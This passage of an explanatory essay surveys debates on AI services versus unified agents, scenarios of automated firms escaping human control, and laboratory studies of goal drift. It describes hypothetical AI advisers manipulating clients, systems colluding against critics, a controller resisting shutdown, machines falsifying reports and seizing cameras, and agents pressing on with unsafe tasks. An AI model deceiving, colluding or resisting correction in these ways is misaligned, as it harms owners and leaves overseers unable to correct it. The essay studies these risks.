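2. Another service turns the conversation into a specification with a budget, an output and a list of limits. A model trained to predict what people approve of helps it add limits that almost anyone would want.
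3. Design services generate many possible plants. Simulators score each one against the specification, and a library stores good designs for reuse.
4. Competing services search the designs for faults and report risks that the design services missed.
5. The owner chooses from a short list.
6. People and other services build and run the plant, while monitoring services track its performance. Developers use the results to improve the design services.

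Software can shorten the list by dropping any plan that another plan beats on every count. Suppose plan A costs $1.7 million and makes 40 decibels of noise at the nearest house, plan B costs $1.5 million and makes 50, and plan C costs $1.8 million and makes 45. Plan C costs more and is louder than plan A, so the software can drop it. The choice between A and B depends on how much quiet is worth, which the owner judges. On the bakery scale, she keeps the decision at level 5 and approves the important ones at level 4.

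The arrangement depends on honest advice. Yudkowsky worried that a program would learn to give whatever explanations people accept, and Drexler agrees that an adviser trained to produce results will tend to manipulate its client. Suppose a plan would earn the client $40,000 a year. If the adviser describes it frankly, she accepts with a probability of 0.5, so the expected result is $20,000. If the adviser plays down the plan's noise, the probability rises to 0.9 and the expected result to $36,000. Drexler's remedy is to score advice by the result expected if the client accepts it. Both descriptions then score $40,000, so the adviser gains nothing by playing down the noise.

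The remedy removes one incentive to deceive, but it doesn't reward frankness. It could also fail if developers estimate the score from the clients who accept. Suppose the plan earns $60,000 for owners with savings and $20,000 for those without, and equal numbers of both accept. An adviser that words its message to put off owners without savings raises its average from $40,000 to $60,000 without improving the plan. Drexler expects a different problem, which is that when developers compete for users, the most appealing advice may win even if it harms the people who follow it.

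Drexler sees little pressure on people to give up strategic decisions. They will let machines make tactical decisions when speed matters, as when a missile is approaching or a market is moving. But a strategy takes effect over months or years, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options for people to choose from. Ngo replies that a firm has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI system's advice or on another's execution of it. The systems might then merge into one that makes the decisions itself, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. By Ngo's account, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. They differ mainly on how likely it is. A hired executive is easier to replace than an owner who answers to nobody and has her own reasons to stay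 in charge.

Services may also help people with some aims more than others. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of the report relays the worry that AI services will naturally be better at meeting objective criteria, such as clicks or profits, than at providing real value to a site's users. An owner free to choose among plans could still get much better plans for raising sales than for serving the neighbourhood.

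### Whether bounded parts add up to one agent

Instrumental convergence is the usual reason for expecting capable systems to seek power. Drexler answers it with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A very intelligent system could therefore have a goal as small as translating one sentence, and acquiring factories would only delay the translation. Developers can further discourage planning beyond the task by penalising the system during training for the computing power it uses.

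This reasoning is more convincing for long-term subgoals than for interference that takes little effort. In the earlier example, a controller with a single day's order had no reason to rent another oven, but it could still gain by disabling the owner's stop button.

Drexler also argues that a group of rational agents need not behave like a rational agent. Suppose three services rank plans A, B and C and decide by majority vote. The cost service prefers A to B to C, the speed service prefers B to C to A, and the safety service prefers C to A to B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No single utility function can represent these choices, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. But many groups are less divided. If a coordinator scores every plan by profit and always picks the highest, the collection maximises that score. The actor and critic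 that Kenton and colleagues analysed also pursue a reward together, though neither does so alone. Drexler's argument therefore shows that services need not form an agent, but not whether a particular collection does.

Separate systems could also collude. Drexler says this is easier when there are few participants, they have similar histories and objectives, they make repeated decisions that everyone can observe, and the plot can survive some defections. Designers can reverse all these conditions by using many different systems, rewarding some for exposing the others' mistakes, giving each only the information it needs, and clearing its memory between problems. If each of ten independent critics has a 20 per cent chance of going along with a deception, the chance that all ten do is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if the critics are instead copies that always respond alike, the chance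 is still 20 per cent.

Collections of AI services can also go wrong without any coordinated plan. Drexler warns that interactions between services may produce unintended agent-like behaviour, and that there is no sharp boundary between agents and other systems. He expects a collection of services to show what he calls tropisms, which are tendencies towards preserving itself and acquiring resources that arise from local incentives. For instance, useful software tends to survive because customers keep paying for it. He says that calling this a will is like attributing a will to an ecosystem or an economy. The comparison is fair, but an economy can be very hard to redirect even though it has no will.

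The other dangers he acknowledges do not require agent-like behaviour. Criminals could use powerful services, firms could use them to make products more addictive, and automation could put people out of work sooner than expected.

### Tasks that do not divide neatly

Ngo sums up his objections as a trade-off. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. His example of a task that is hard to divide among services is writing his reply to Drexler. He had to keep an impression of the whole theory in mind, revise that impression as he wrote, and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. He doesn't see how one service could understand the theory and pass that understanding to another that writes essays.

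Ngo allows that an advanced AI system could have parts, but he objects that people would have to specify, or at least understand, the parts and their connections, and that systems which learn their own internal structure usually perform better. Without a requirement like this, he adds, each lobe of the human brain could be called a service, and the combination would still be as dangerous as any agent. People also use much the same mental faculties for most tasks, so he expects one system with those faculties to be more efficient than many services that duplicate them. It could also learn new tasks quickly, whereas narrow services would need retraining.

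Drexler points to companies, which achieve more than any individual because chemists, accountants and engineers learn and work separately. He also describes a Google translation system in which a managing component sent each sentence fragment to a few of thousands of small networks. This example shows that division of labour can be efficient even within an apparently indivisible task. It also supports Ngo, because the networks developed their specialities during training, and a human designer would be very unlikely to choose such peculiar ones.

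Drexler and Ngo disagree most sharply about the component that makes the plans. Drexler treats planning as a bounded service. The system receives a specification, searches for designs within a fixed time and budget, and stops when it delivers them. Others decide whether to use the designs. Ngo asks what happens when a project needs an overseer, a service trained to combine the other services for whatever task comes up. The overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to carry out and monitor a plan from start to finish. If it had goals, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. If so, they disagree about whether the divided version could compete with a single overseer.

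Limiting planning time does not limit the effects of the plan. The design service in the example could finish in an hour and still recommend a plant that ruins the neighbourhood's water supply. Drexler relies on critics and people to catch this, which is reasonable when they can understand the plan. An overseer that also carries out the plan, as the bakery's orchestrator does, creates a further problem because it can respond to attempts to change it.

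In an online exchange with Drexler, Soares argued that dividing an advanced AI system into services leads to one of two problems. Either designers leave out the heart of intelligence and the services are too weak to matter, or one component has enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what people intend. Drexler replied that he never assumed the components must have limited intelligence. He claims that highly intelligent systems would find it hard to collude under conditions that designers can easily create. In his report, he adds that a system clever enough to deduce that others like it exist would also deduce that some systems are unlike it and might expose it.

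This answer makes safety depend largely on the systems around a component rather than on the component itself. A very capable planner may be safe if equally capable critics can inspect its plans, but much weaker critics might approve a plan whose harm they can't detect. Soares's second possibility therefore remains open, although it doesn't prove that the method fails, and designers could reduce the danger it describes.

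Ngo agrees with parts of the model. He expects services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system surpasses people at nearly everything, and he considers a superintelligent collection of services much less likely than a unified agent to cause an existential catastrophe. He still wants technical researchers to concentrate on agents, because a small reduction in a large risk can be worth more than a large reduction in a small one. For example, cutting a 50 per cent risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5 per cent risk by nine-tenths removes four and a half.

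### Open agency

In early 2023, Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* revised this account to cover large language models. These models can produce many different plans from one prompt, and people discard most of what the models generate. Drexler proposed organising the models into an "open agency" that works more like a well-run organisation than a single mind.

| | Unified agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
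| Goals | Inside the agent, and may include gaining power | People supply them as prompts |
| Plans | Inside the agent and possibly secret | Several models propose them and others help to select them |
| Actions | The agent carries them out | Separate systems carry them out in small steps |
| Control | People face a powerful and possibly deceptive system | Independent systems monitor the results, and people revise the plans |

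The most important change from 2019 is that an open agency divides roles and not necessarily abilities. Drexler says that large and very capable models could fill any or all of the roles. This answers Soares better than the older picture of a translator and a route planner, because it allows every component to be generally intelligent. But it also gives up some protection, because a translator that can't plan poses no danger from planning, while a general model used as a translator is harmless only if it stays in that role or something stops it from leaving.

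Readers of the post disagreed about whether open agencies could compete, and none offered measurements. One thought that their decisions would be too slow to defeat a hostile AI system, and saw strong pressure within the agency to obtain larger budgets. A defender replied that most of the evaluation could be automatic, and that a model would risk being replaced if its deception was found in the logs. The same reader guessed that the method would need 10 to 20 times as much hardware to run, which would be acceptable mainly where a firm was held responsible for serious failures. Another reader expected little loss of performance, arguing that thinking can largely be separated from wanting.

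A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* also challenged the assumption that people could easily redirect an agency by changing its prompt. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, yet their goals can be very hard to change. Well-behaved components can also produce a bad result together, as when each fisherman takes a reasonable catch and the stock collapses. The commenter rightly concluded that researchers would have to analyse particular designs in detail. Changing a prompt may immediately change what one model does, but the rest of the bakery will still have contracts, rotas and measures designed for the old goal.

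### One general model in many roles

The first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, appeared a month after the 2019 report. Drexler later described the advances since then as strange and rapid, and they contradict one of his main expectations, that efficient training would remove abilities that a system didn't need. He had argued that a good translation system would therefore never plan a vehicle's route, just as a bus will never set a speed record. He had also found it hard to imagine one system generalising across the whole range of human knowledge.

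By 2026, a single general model could translate a recipe, plan a delivery round, write stock-control software and criticise its own work. For many jobs, firms now give such a model instructions instead of training a narrow one. Cost probably explains part of the error in expecting firms to rely on narrow models. A developer trains a general model once and spreads the expense over many customers, so each customer pays little for the abilities it doesn't use.

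Other parts of Drexler's 2019 account have held up well. Translation no longer needs a specialised system, but it remains a bounded task that benefits from broad knowledge. Developers still mostly train models centrally, release them with fixed weights and later replace them with new versions. They use AI to help develop AI, and they combine models into larger systems by giving them roles. The agents they sell usually work on tasks customers set and do not redesign themselves, so they are closer to Drexler's task-focused products than to the AGI agents he thought unnecessary. But demand for these agents suggests that, as Ngo expected, many customers would rather hand over a whole job than choose among plans at every stage.

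The loss of specialisation weakens a safeguard that Drexler suggested, which was to follow what a system was doing by watching which services it called. A food producer's system would normally call services for cooking and delivery, and a call to one for making nerve poisons would trigger a warning. A general model may already cover both subjects and make no such call. Its owner has to monitor its reasoning and actions, and restrict its permissions, because its assigned task no longer indicates what it can do.

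The calculation with ten independent critics also no longer applies if copies of one model write the plan, check it and carry it out, because they may share the same blind spots. Using models from several developers would help, though models trained on similar data can still make similar mistakes. In the Hugging Face attack that Levine cites, agents took up a goal from another agent. Drexler's precautions against collusion include restricting the kind of contact that lets systems pass goals to one another, so the attack is evidence only about systems that lack those precautions.

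*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, an essay in circulation by December 2025, argues that current systems show "responsive agency", meaning they apply their intelligence when somebody prompts them or gives them a role. It attributes this to how developers select and train models, a process very different from animal evolution. The description fits a question-answering chatbot very well, but it is less reassuring about an orchestrator, because an orchestrator's role can last for months and require it to choose subgoals, and its prompts can come from another AI system.

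A series of bounded tasks can also serve an unbounded aim. A commenter on the open agency post described systems that work in short sessions and lose their short-term memory after each one. A bakery needs more continuity than that, so its orchestrator might leave notes every evening for the next morning's session. Each session would still be a bounded service, and an orchestrator working only on the next day's order would never rent another oven. But if the notes included a goal to keep growing the bakery, renting the oven could make sense, and the sessions together would be pursuing growth with no end date. The owner would still be setting that goal only if she had written it in the notes, or had at least read it there and chosen not to remove it.

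## Scenarios in which automated firms pursue aims nobody chose

An orchestrator's nightly notes could keep a bakery growing long after its owner had lost interest in growth, but she could still read the notes and delete the goal. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on risks from AI, imagined an economy in which it is too late for such a correction. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) contains several versions of a story in which AI leads to human extinction, although no single person, company or machine brings this about. "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors exist side by side.

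### The Production Web

The first version begins with ordinary office software:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies turn it into management assistants, which analyse a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions.
2. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them, and can even settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, including some chief executives. Firms that hold back fall behind.
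3. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without outside suppliers.
4. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these firms, with generous redundancy payments.
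5. Banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies and leave auditors little to examine. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to bring a case under competition law, which looks for harm to consumers.
6. Company boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on them too heavily, and their sites are too well defended, for anyone to stop them.
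7. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

At the second step, the software moves from giving advice to controlling full workflows. Nobody decides to let it choose a firm's aims. Critch writes that each firm could be loosely described as maximising production in its sector, but that its true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, which developers tuned during the early boom to produce good business practices.

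A bakery controller could acquire an aim nobody chose even if its instructions had no faults. Suppose it was trained during years when selling more bread always made the owner richer. Training would have equally rewarded a tendency to sell more bread and a tendency to enrich the owner, and nobody could tell from the sales records which one the controller had learned. The difference might appear only when the owner wanted to close the shop and retire. If the controller resisted because closing would end sales, it would have a final goal that neither it nor the owner had chosen.

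### What the other versions change

| Version | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Software replaces managers first | Automated firms escape human control |
| 1b | Software replaces engineers first, and management software follows | Same |
| 1c | Some banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports | Same, because countries with looser rules attract the firms and stricter countries give way or lose importance |
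| 1d | Self-running trading organisations spread within months | Same, but much faster |

Version 1c is the most useful for policy because it tests an obvious remedy, better reporting. The remedy fails in this scenario because the countries that demand better reporting compete with countries that don't. Some people also ask their governments to shut the firms down, but that would mean a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

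Version 1d differs from the earlier versions in both speed and behaviour. Its organisations run anonymous news sites and leak true information to make other companies more willing to deal with them. They give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage opposition to a free housing programme, and they send armed drones to some heads of state who are considering a disarmament deal. This is active loss of control, whereas the earlier versions are mostly passive until people try to intervene. The slow versions therefore better support the idea that humans could lose control without a machine plotting against them.

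### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process", or RAAP, for a process that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

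Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that roles such as producer and consumer explain the important decisions in these processes better than particular agents do. An investigator should therefore ask whether a market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators before asking what any one firm is likely to do.

A process this robust probably has a control loop that keeps it on course, as a thermostat keeps a room warm. In the Production Web, the loop is competition. A firm that produces more slowly than its rivals loses customers, has less to invest and shrinks, while faster firms take over its business. This pressure stays the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks automate or disappear.

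Changing the conditions under which automated firms compete can delay their spread more than closing some of them. Suppose, as a simple model, that automated bakeries have 10 per cent of a market and grow by 20 per cent a year, while bakeries with human managers grow by 5 per cent. The automated bakeries reach half the market after about 16 years. If a regulator closes half of them at the start, the rest reach that share only about five years later. If the regulator instead halves their growth advantage by taxing them so that they grow by 12.5 per cent a year, they take about 32 years. Critch suspects that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies won't be enough to stop a harmful process, and may even be harder than changing the structure around them. He considers both kinds of intervention valuable and probably necessary.

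The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that automation brings an advantage. If both kinds of bakery grow at the same rate, the automated ones stay at 10 per cent for ever. A reviewer of the post similarly criticised nearly all the scenarios for assuming that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large firms can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation.

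Keeping people in the process doesn't necessarily break the loop. In another of Critch's stories, two countries deter each other with systems that detect attacks. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, people monitor the systems and have public orders to retaliate. A false alarm starts a catastrophic war in both versions. Likewise, a bakery owner who has to approve every cost-saving plan or go bankrupt no longer has much control.

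### Whether such a process is an agent

Critch recommends against treating these processes as agents because he expects that this would cause more confusion than it is worth. He does offer an informal definition for people who want one. A process that runs on several host agents is itself an agent if it meets two conditions:

- Its boundary cuts across the boundaries of its hosts. A bakery, for instance, includes what a baker does at work but not what she does at home.
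- It tends to keep functioning when somebody interferes with one of the hosts, as a bakery does when a baker falls ill.

Many companies would meet both conditions, and so would the competitive economy in the Production Web. But the second condition, like Flint's definition of an optimising system, only requires recovery from disturbance. Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system adapts to new consequences is stricter. If customers began paying extra for slow baking, the market would favour slow bakers, but perhaps only because individual firms had adapted or failed. Critch's advice therefore seems right for the market as a whole, but it leaves open whether the firms in it are agents.

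### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that competition does not explain why the firms turn against people. A firm whose AI systems faithfully served its owners would also automate, join the same network of trades and produce at about the same efficiency. Competition makes firms produce a lot, but it doesn't require them to value production for its own sake. He asked at what point a firm would stop using its resources for its shareholders.

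Two automated bakeries might each earn $1 million a year, reinvest $900,000 of it, and look identical to competitors. If both owners then asked for the whole million, the first bakery might pay it while the second bought more ovens. Competition explains why both had been reinvesting, but only the system running the second bakery has a goal of its own that conflicts with the owner's. According to Christiano, either somebody delegated work to a system that valued production in itself, which is an ordinary alignment failure, or the firms' systems somehow developed a new goal together. If they developed it together, Critch would have to explain how.

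Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, so developers are more likely to improve it than to perfect it. He also thought that people might already be on a slippery slope towards collectively pursuing aims foreign to them. Christiano, by contrast, thought that today's economy produces things mostly because people eventually want them.

The discussion continued in April 2021, after Christiano sketched his own catastrophe, in which machines run factories, investment and defence. Critch asked whether the individual machines were misaligned or only the whole collection. Christiano answered that every machine was misaligned. Each one looked for plans that people would later judge to be good, regardless of whether people got what they wanted. A factory that fabricated its earnings report, for example, could predict that its customers would be unhappy when they found out. In his scenario,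 such machines eventually took over the cameras and records that people relied on, so everything looked fine.

Christiano granted that AI could pose existential risks even if every system tried to do what its operators wanted, but he maintained that such systems would be enough to avoid the Production Web. Critch believed that such confidence rested on a confused idea of alignment, and asked for a more exact account of what the designers intended. Christiano replied that designers and users want a large and messy range of things, such as safety, status and a good life for their children, and that they invest in companies to achieve these ends. They did not resolve the disagreement.

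Christiano's objection succeeds against the story as Critch wrote it. Firms whose true objectives are opaque by-products of training are already misaligned, so the story can't show that competition would be fatal among firms that served their owners well. However, firms that are loyal to their owners can still harm everybody else, and sometimes the owners too. Suppose each of 1,000 firms can earn $1 million by drawing on a shared water supply, but in doing so causes $5 million of damage, spread equally among all the firms' owners. A firm's own owners bear only $5,000 of the damage it causes, so a controller loyal to them draws the water. If all 1,000 firms do the same, each group of owners gains $1 million and loses $5 million.

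Christiano expected aligned systems to explain such dangers to people and advise them on policies to prevent the harm. Those policies might include a binding limit on how much water each firm could take. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether people with honest advisers could agree on limits quickly enough and enforce them against competitors abroad.

### The ascended economy

Five years before Critch's post, Scott Alexander worried about an economy that no longer served any human purpose. In *Ascended Economy?*, a post on Slate Star Codex, he imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve humanity, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice.

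The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, each time for good business reasons. An algorithmic investment fund buys the company, which eventually makes batteries only for lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The economy could keep growing by every usual measure, and even expand into space, without benefiting anyone.

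Alexander also considers how such an economy could arise, and concludes that it should form only by accident. A mining company might trade steel to a robot company for robots, and the two could expand indefinitely without a human customer. But he reasons that the first companies had to sell to people, the next could sell to companies that sold to people, and so on, and that human investors funded all of them. Those investors would not pay for a closed loop that served no one.

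His example of an accident is real. Two sellers' pricing programs once raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised the prices by about 27 per cent, enough to take a $100 book past $20 million in 52 rounds. Neither seller wanted this result, and neither program had it as a target. It was easy to reverse because nobody had to buy the book and a person could reset the price.

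Small errors could also accumulate along a supply chain. Alexander imagines a hundred layers of companies between a raw-materials firm and the nearest human customer, each serving the one before it slightly wrongly. If each company preserved 99 per cent of what the previous one wanted, and no errors cancelled out, the last would preserve only about 37 per cent of what the customer wanted. This is one way Critch's point about degrees of alignment could matter. But real customers can complain or stop paying, which corrects many errors before they travel that far.

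One reader doubted that consumers could be replaced, since even a largely automated economy would leave some extremely rich people whose AI systems worked for them. Alexander didn't expect this future, and thought it more likely that a laboratory would produce a superintelligent system before such an economy could form.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument beyond companies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on them. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do this work more cheaply, institutions lose a reason to look after people, even if capabilities improve only gradually and no AI system seeks power.

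Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens and can often ignore them. A state that raised most of its revenue from automated firms might be able to do the same. Voters would normally expect the state to correct the economy, but rich firms can influence the state, and both can influence the culture that shapes what voters ask for. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect that losing human influence in one of these systems would make it harder to preserve in the others.

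Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded much as Christiano had to Critch. He doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers had found a cheap way to align individual AI systems with their designers' intentions. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power. His reply is strong for people who own capable AI systems, since they could keep drawing an income and learn early of threats to it. It is weaker for people who own nothing and whose influence comes from their work, because even a faithful AI adviser might have no way to restore their bargaining power.

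In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, a government could neglect its citizens simply because it no longer depended on them, even if firms had no goals of their own. The scenario therefore relies less than the Production Web on a particular kind of training failure. But the oil states show that dependence on citizens is not the only thing that matters. Norway has large oil revenues and a responsive government, and it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

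### Whether a firm can have goals that none of its parts has

The philosophy of organisations supports the second possibility in Christiano's objection, that many systems might develop a goal together. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right. To be one, it has to form something like beliefs about the world, have aims, and act on both together. Companies and courts can do this through their procedures, without a group mind or any consciousness beyond that of their members.

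A group can reach a decision that all its members reject because of how it combines their views. Suppose a bakery's three directors agree to open a second site only if demand will last, credit will stay cheap and enough bakers are available. They vote on each condition separately.

| | Demand will last | Credit will stay cheap | Bakers are available | Open a second site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
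| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Firm | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes |

The firm now aims to open a second site, although every director thinks it shouldn't. Persuading individual directors wouldn't help, because they already oppose the plan. Somebody would have to change the procedure, for instance by putting the plan itself to a vote. Three AI systems that advised a controller in the same way could produce the same result.

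The second site is only a subgoal, since the directors may all want the bakery to make money. Alexander's battery company comes closer to having a final goal. Its people want wages, a yacht or a pension, and perhaps none of them values the company's profit for its own sake. Yet anyone predicting what the company will do should assume that it pursues profit. On Dennett's account, that is enough for the company to have that goal. A stricter philosopher could reply that profit is just the means all these people have agreed on, and that they could change it together.

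Automating a firm weakens the reply that people can change its aim, because it removes those people. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) compares corporations with AI systems and treats both as possible non-human agents that raise similar questions about responsibility. If a corporation can be an agent while consisting of people, replacing them with software would not necessarily end its agency. It might make the corporation pursue its aims more consistently, since human employees sometimes refuse orders or report crimes.

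Group agency makes the Production Web easier to understand, since a group can adopt an aim its members don't share, as the directors' vote shows. But Critch would still need to show why groups of well-aligned systems would come to value production above their owners' interests, rather than adopt some other aim or none. Instrumental convergence could explain why firms with different aims would all defend their sites, but not where those aims came from.

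### Judging the scenarios

These stories are most useful for showing that an outcome is possible and for finding the steps it depends on, which a coherent story can do even if nothing like it ever happens. For example, comparing the Production Web's first two versions suggests that protecting managers' jobs from automation would achieve little if automating engineers' jobs led to the same outcome. Christiano's objection concerns another weak point, since the story fails if owners can still direct their firms.

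Critch's story does not show how likely the outcome is. The first version has seven steps. If each had an 80 per cent chance of following from the previous ones, the whole sequence would have about a 21 per cent chance of happening. At 50 per cent per step, the chance would be under 1 per cent. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities. Alternative routes raise the total, which is why Critch tells the story several ways, but his versions all assume that competition rewards automation strongly and for a long time. If that assumption is wrong, every version becomes less likely.

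Critch suggests that readers who can easily imagine his stories probably find the market forces behind them realistic. That may be so, but vivid detail also makes a story easier to imagine, even though each detail is one more thing that has to come true. Another reviewer of the post accepted that structural problems were important but thought the largest dangers came from agents, and so considered the post a distraction.

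Better evidence would have to come from real firms and AI systems. Economists could track how much automated firms sell to one another and how much to people. Shareholders could find out whether they can still take money out of an automated firm, or close it, against its software's recommendation. Experimenters can already study smaller parts of these scenarios, such as whether simulated sellers coordinate their prices without being told to.

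## Laboratory tests of how AI systems hold and change goals

Simulated sellers do coordinate their prices without instructions to do so. Language models running competing vending machines in 2026 experiments proposed minimum prices to one another because this helped them earn money, which was the goal in their instructions. It is easy to misread such results as evidence that a system has chosen its own purpose. Suppose a bakery's owner tells her orchestrator to sell as much bread as it can. Three different things might happen:

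- It pursues the given goal well, using all its abilities to sell bread.
- It adds a subgoal that she never requested, such as agreeing on a minimum price with the bakery across the road.
- It replaces the final goal, for instance by giving up sales to win baking prizes.

Laboratory tests provide much more evidence about how well models pursue given goals, and about unrequested subgoals, than about replaced final goals.

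### Effort towards a given goal

A model that does a task badly may lack the ability or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, distinguished these cases by testing each ability separately, then predicting from the results how well the model could do on a larger task. Their score runs from 0 for random choices to 1 for full use of the model's abilities.

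The tasks involved three to five virtual blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent, so repeated measurements gave a more accurate estimate. In another, it had to build two towers of nearly equal height while the simulation sometimes changed its moves or inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

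All eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell short of its full ability.

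Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are out of date. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the simulation's replies. A low score also doesn't identify what was competing with the task. For example, developers may have trained the models to give short answers, which would discourage careful measurement.

Agents can neglect steps that would serve their goal, but they can also pursue a goal despite good reasons to stop. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested whether agents that operate a computer would continue a task despite signs that it was unsafe or impossible. The agents showed this tendency in 80.8 per cent of cases, averaged across models. Models trained specifically to use computers showed it less often. An AI judge rated the runs and agreed with human raters about 94 per cent of the time.

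*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a very small test of unrequested subgoals. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, had to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

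The model seemed to adopt the useless key as a subgoal that nobody requested, but it may have taken the key as a hint because the instructions had explained what keys and doors do. It also kept its final goal, reaching the goal square in about 99 per cent of these runs. Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity, which provides evidence that behavioural scores cannot, and could recover a rough map of the grid and some of the moves the model was planning.

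### Goal drift over long runs

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal as a run goes on. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Technical Report* by having four models manage a fictional investment fund. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a run, to give the model a goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals. The model then received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to adopt it.

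A model that put 80 per cent of its budget into the right stocks without this pressure and 60 per cent with it had a drift score of 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With the emissions goal, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that this was the model's only goal.

A harder version tested whether a model would start treating a means as its goal. The model had to make money until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to its real goal of cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, although it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the real goal after 16 rounds of making money. Arike and colleagues also combined the switch with emails urging profit. When they asked GPT-4o mini to state its goal at the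 end of these runs, it usually gave one that didn't match its instructions.

Further tests suggested that the models drifted because they were continuing a pattern in their own record, not because profit had become their final goal. When Arike and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with meaningless sentences, drift rose with the number of these sentences. An equally long stretch of repeated filler in a single message had much less effect. This evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

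Suppose a bakery owner told her orchestrator to save for an oven and then go back to serving the neighbourhood, but it kept saving. Restarting it with a clean record might fix the problem if it kept saving because its record was full of earlier saving, but would not if training had given it a lasting preference for cash.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. Menon and colleagues then had each newer model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. In other tests, they changed the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run or added a user message that contradicted the system prompt.

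| Model | Takes over a drifting run | System prompt gets a new goal | User contradicts the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Return to the assigned goal | Switch | Follow the system prompt in every run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually identifies the right goal but struggles to pursue it | Switches | Follows the system prompt more often than without reasoning |
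| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Takes up the drift | Switches | Usually follows the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Takes up the drift | Keeps the old goal | Follows the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPTs |

A single tendency to obey does not explain these results. Qwen3-235B was fairly good at putting the system prompt above a user's message, yet it adopted another agent's drift and failed to follow a change in the system prompt itself. Holding firmly to a goal can also be a fault, because an orchestrator needs to give up its old goal when its owner changes its instructions. Menon and colleagues warn that agents more resistant to drift may be harder to correct.

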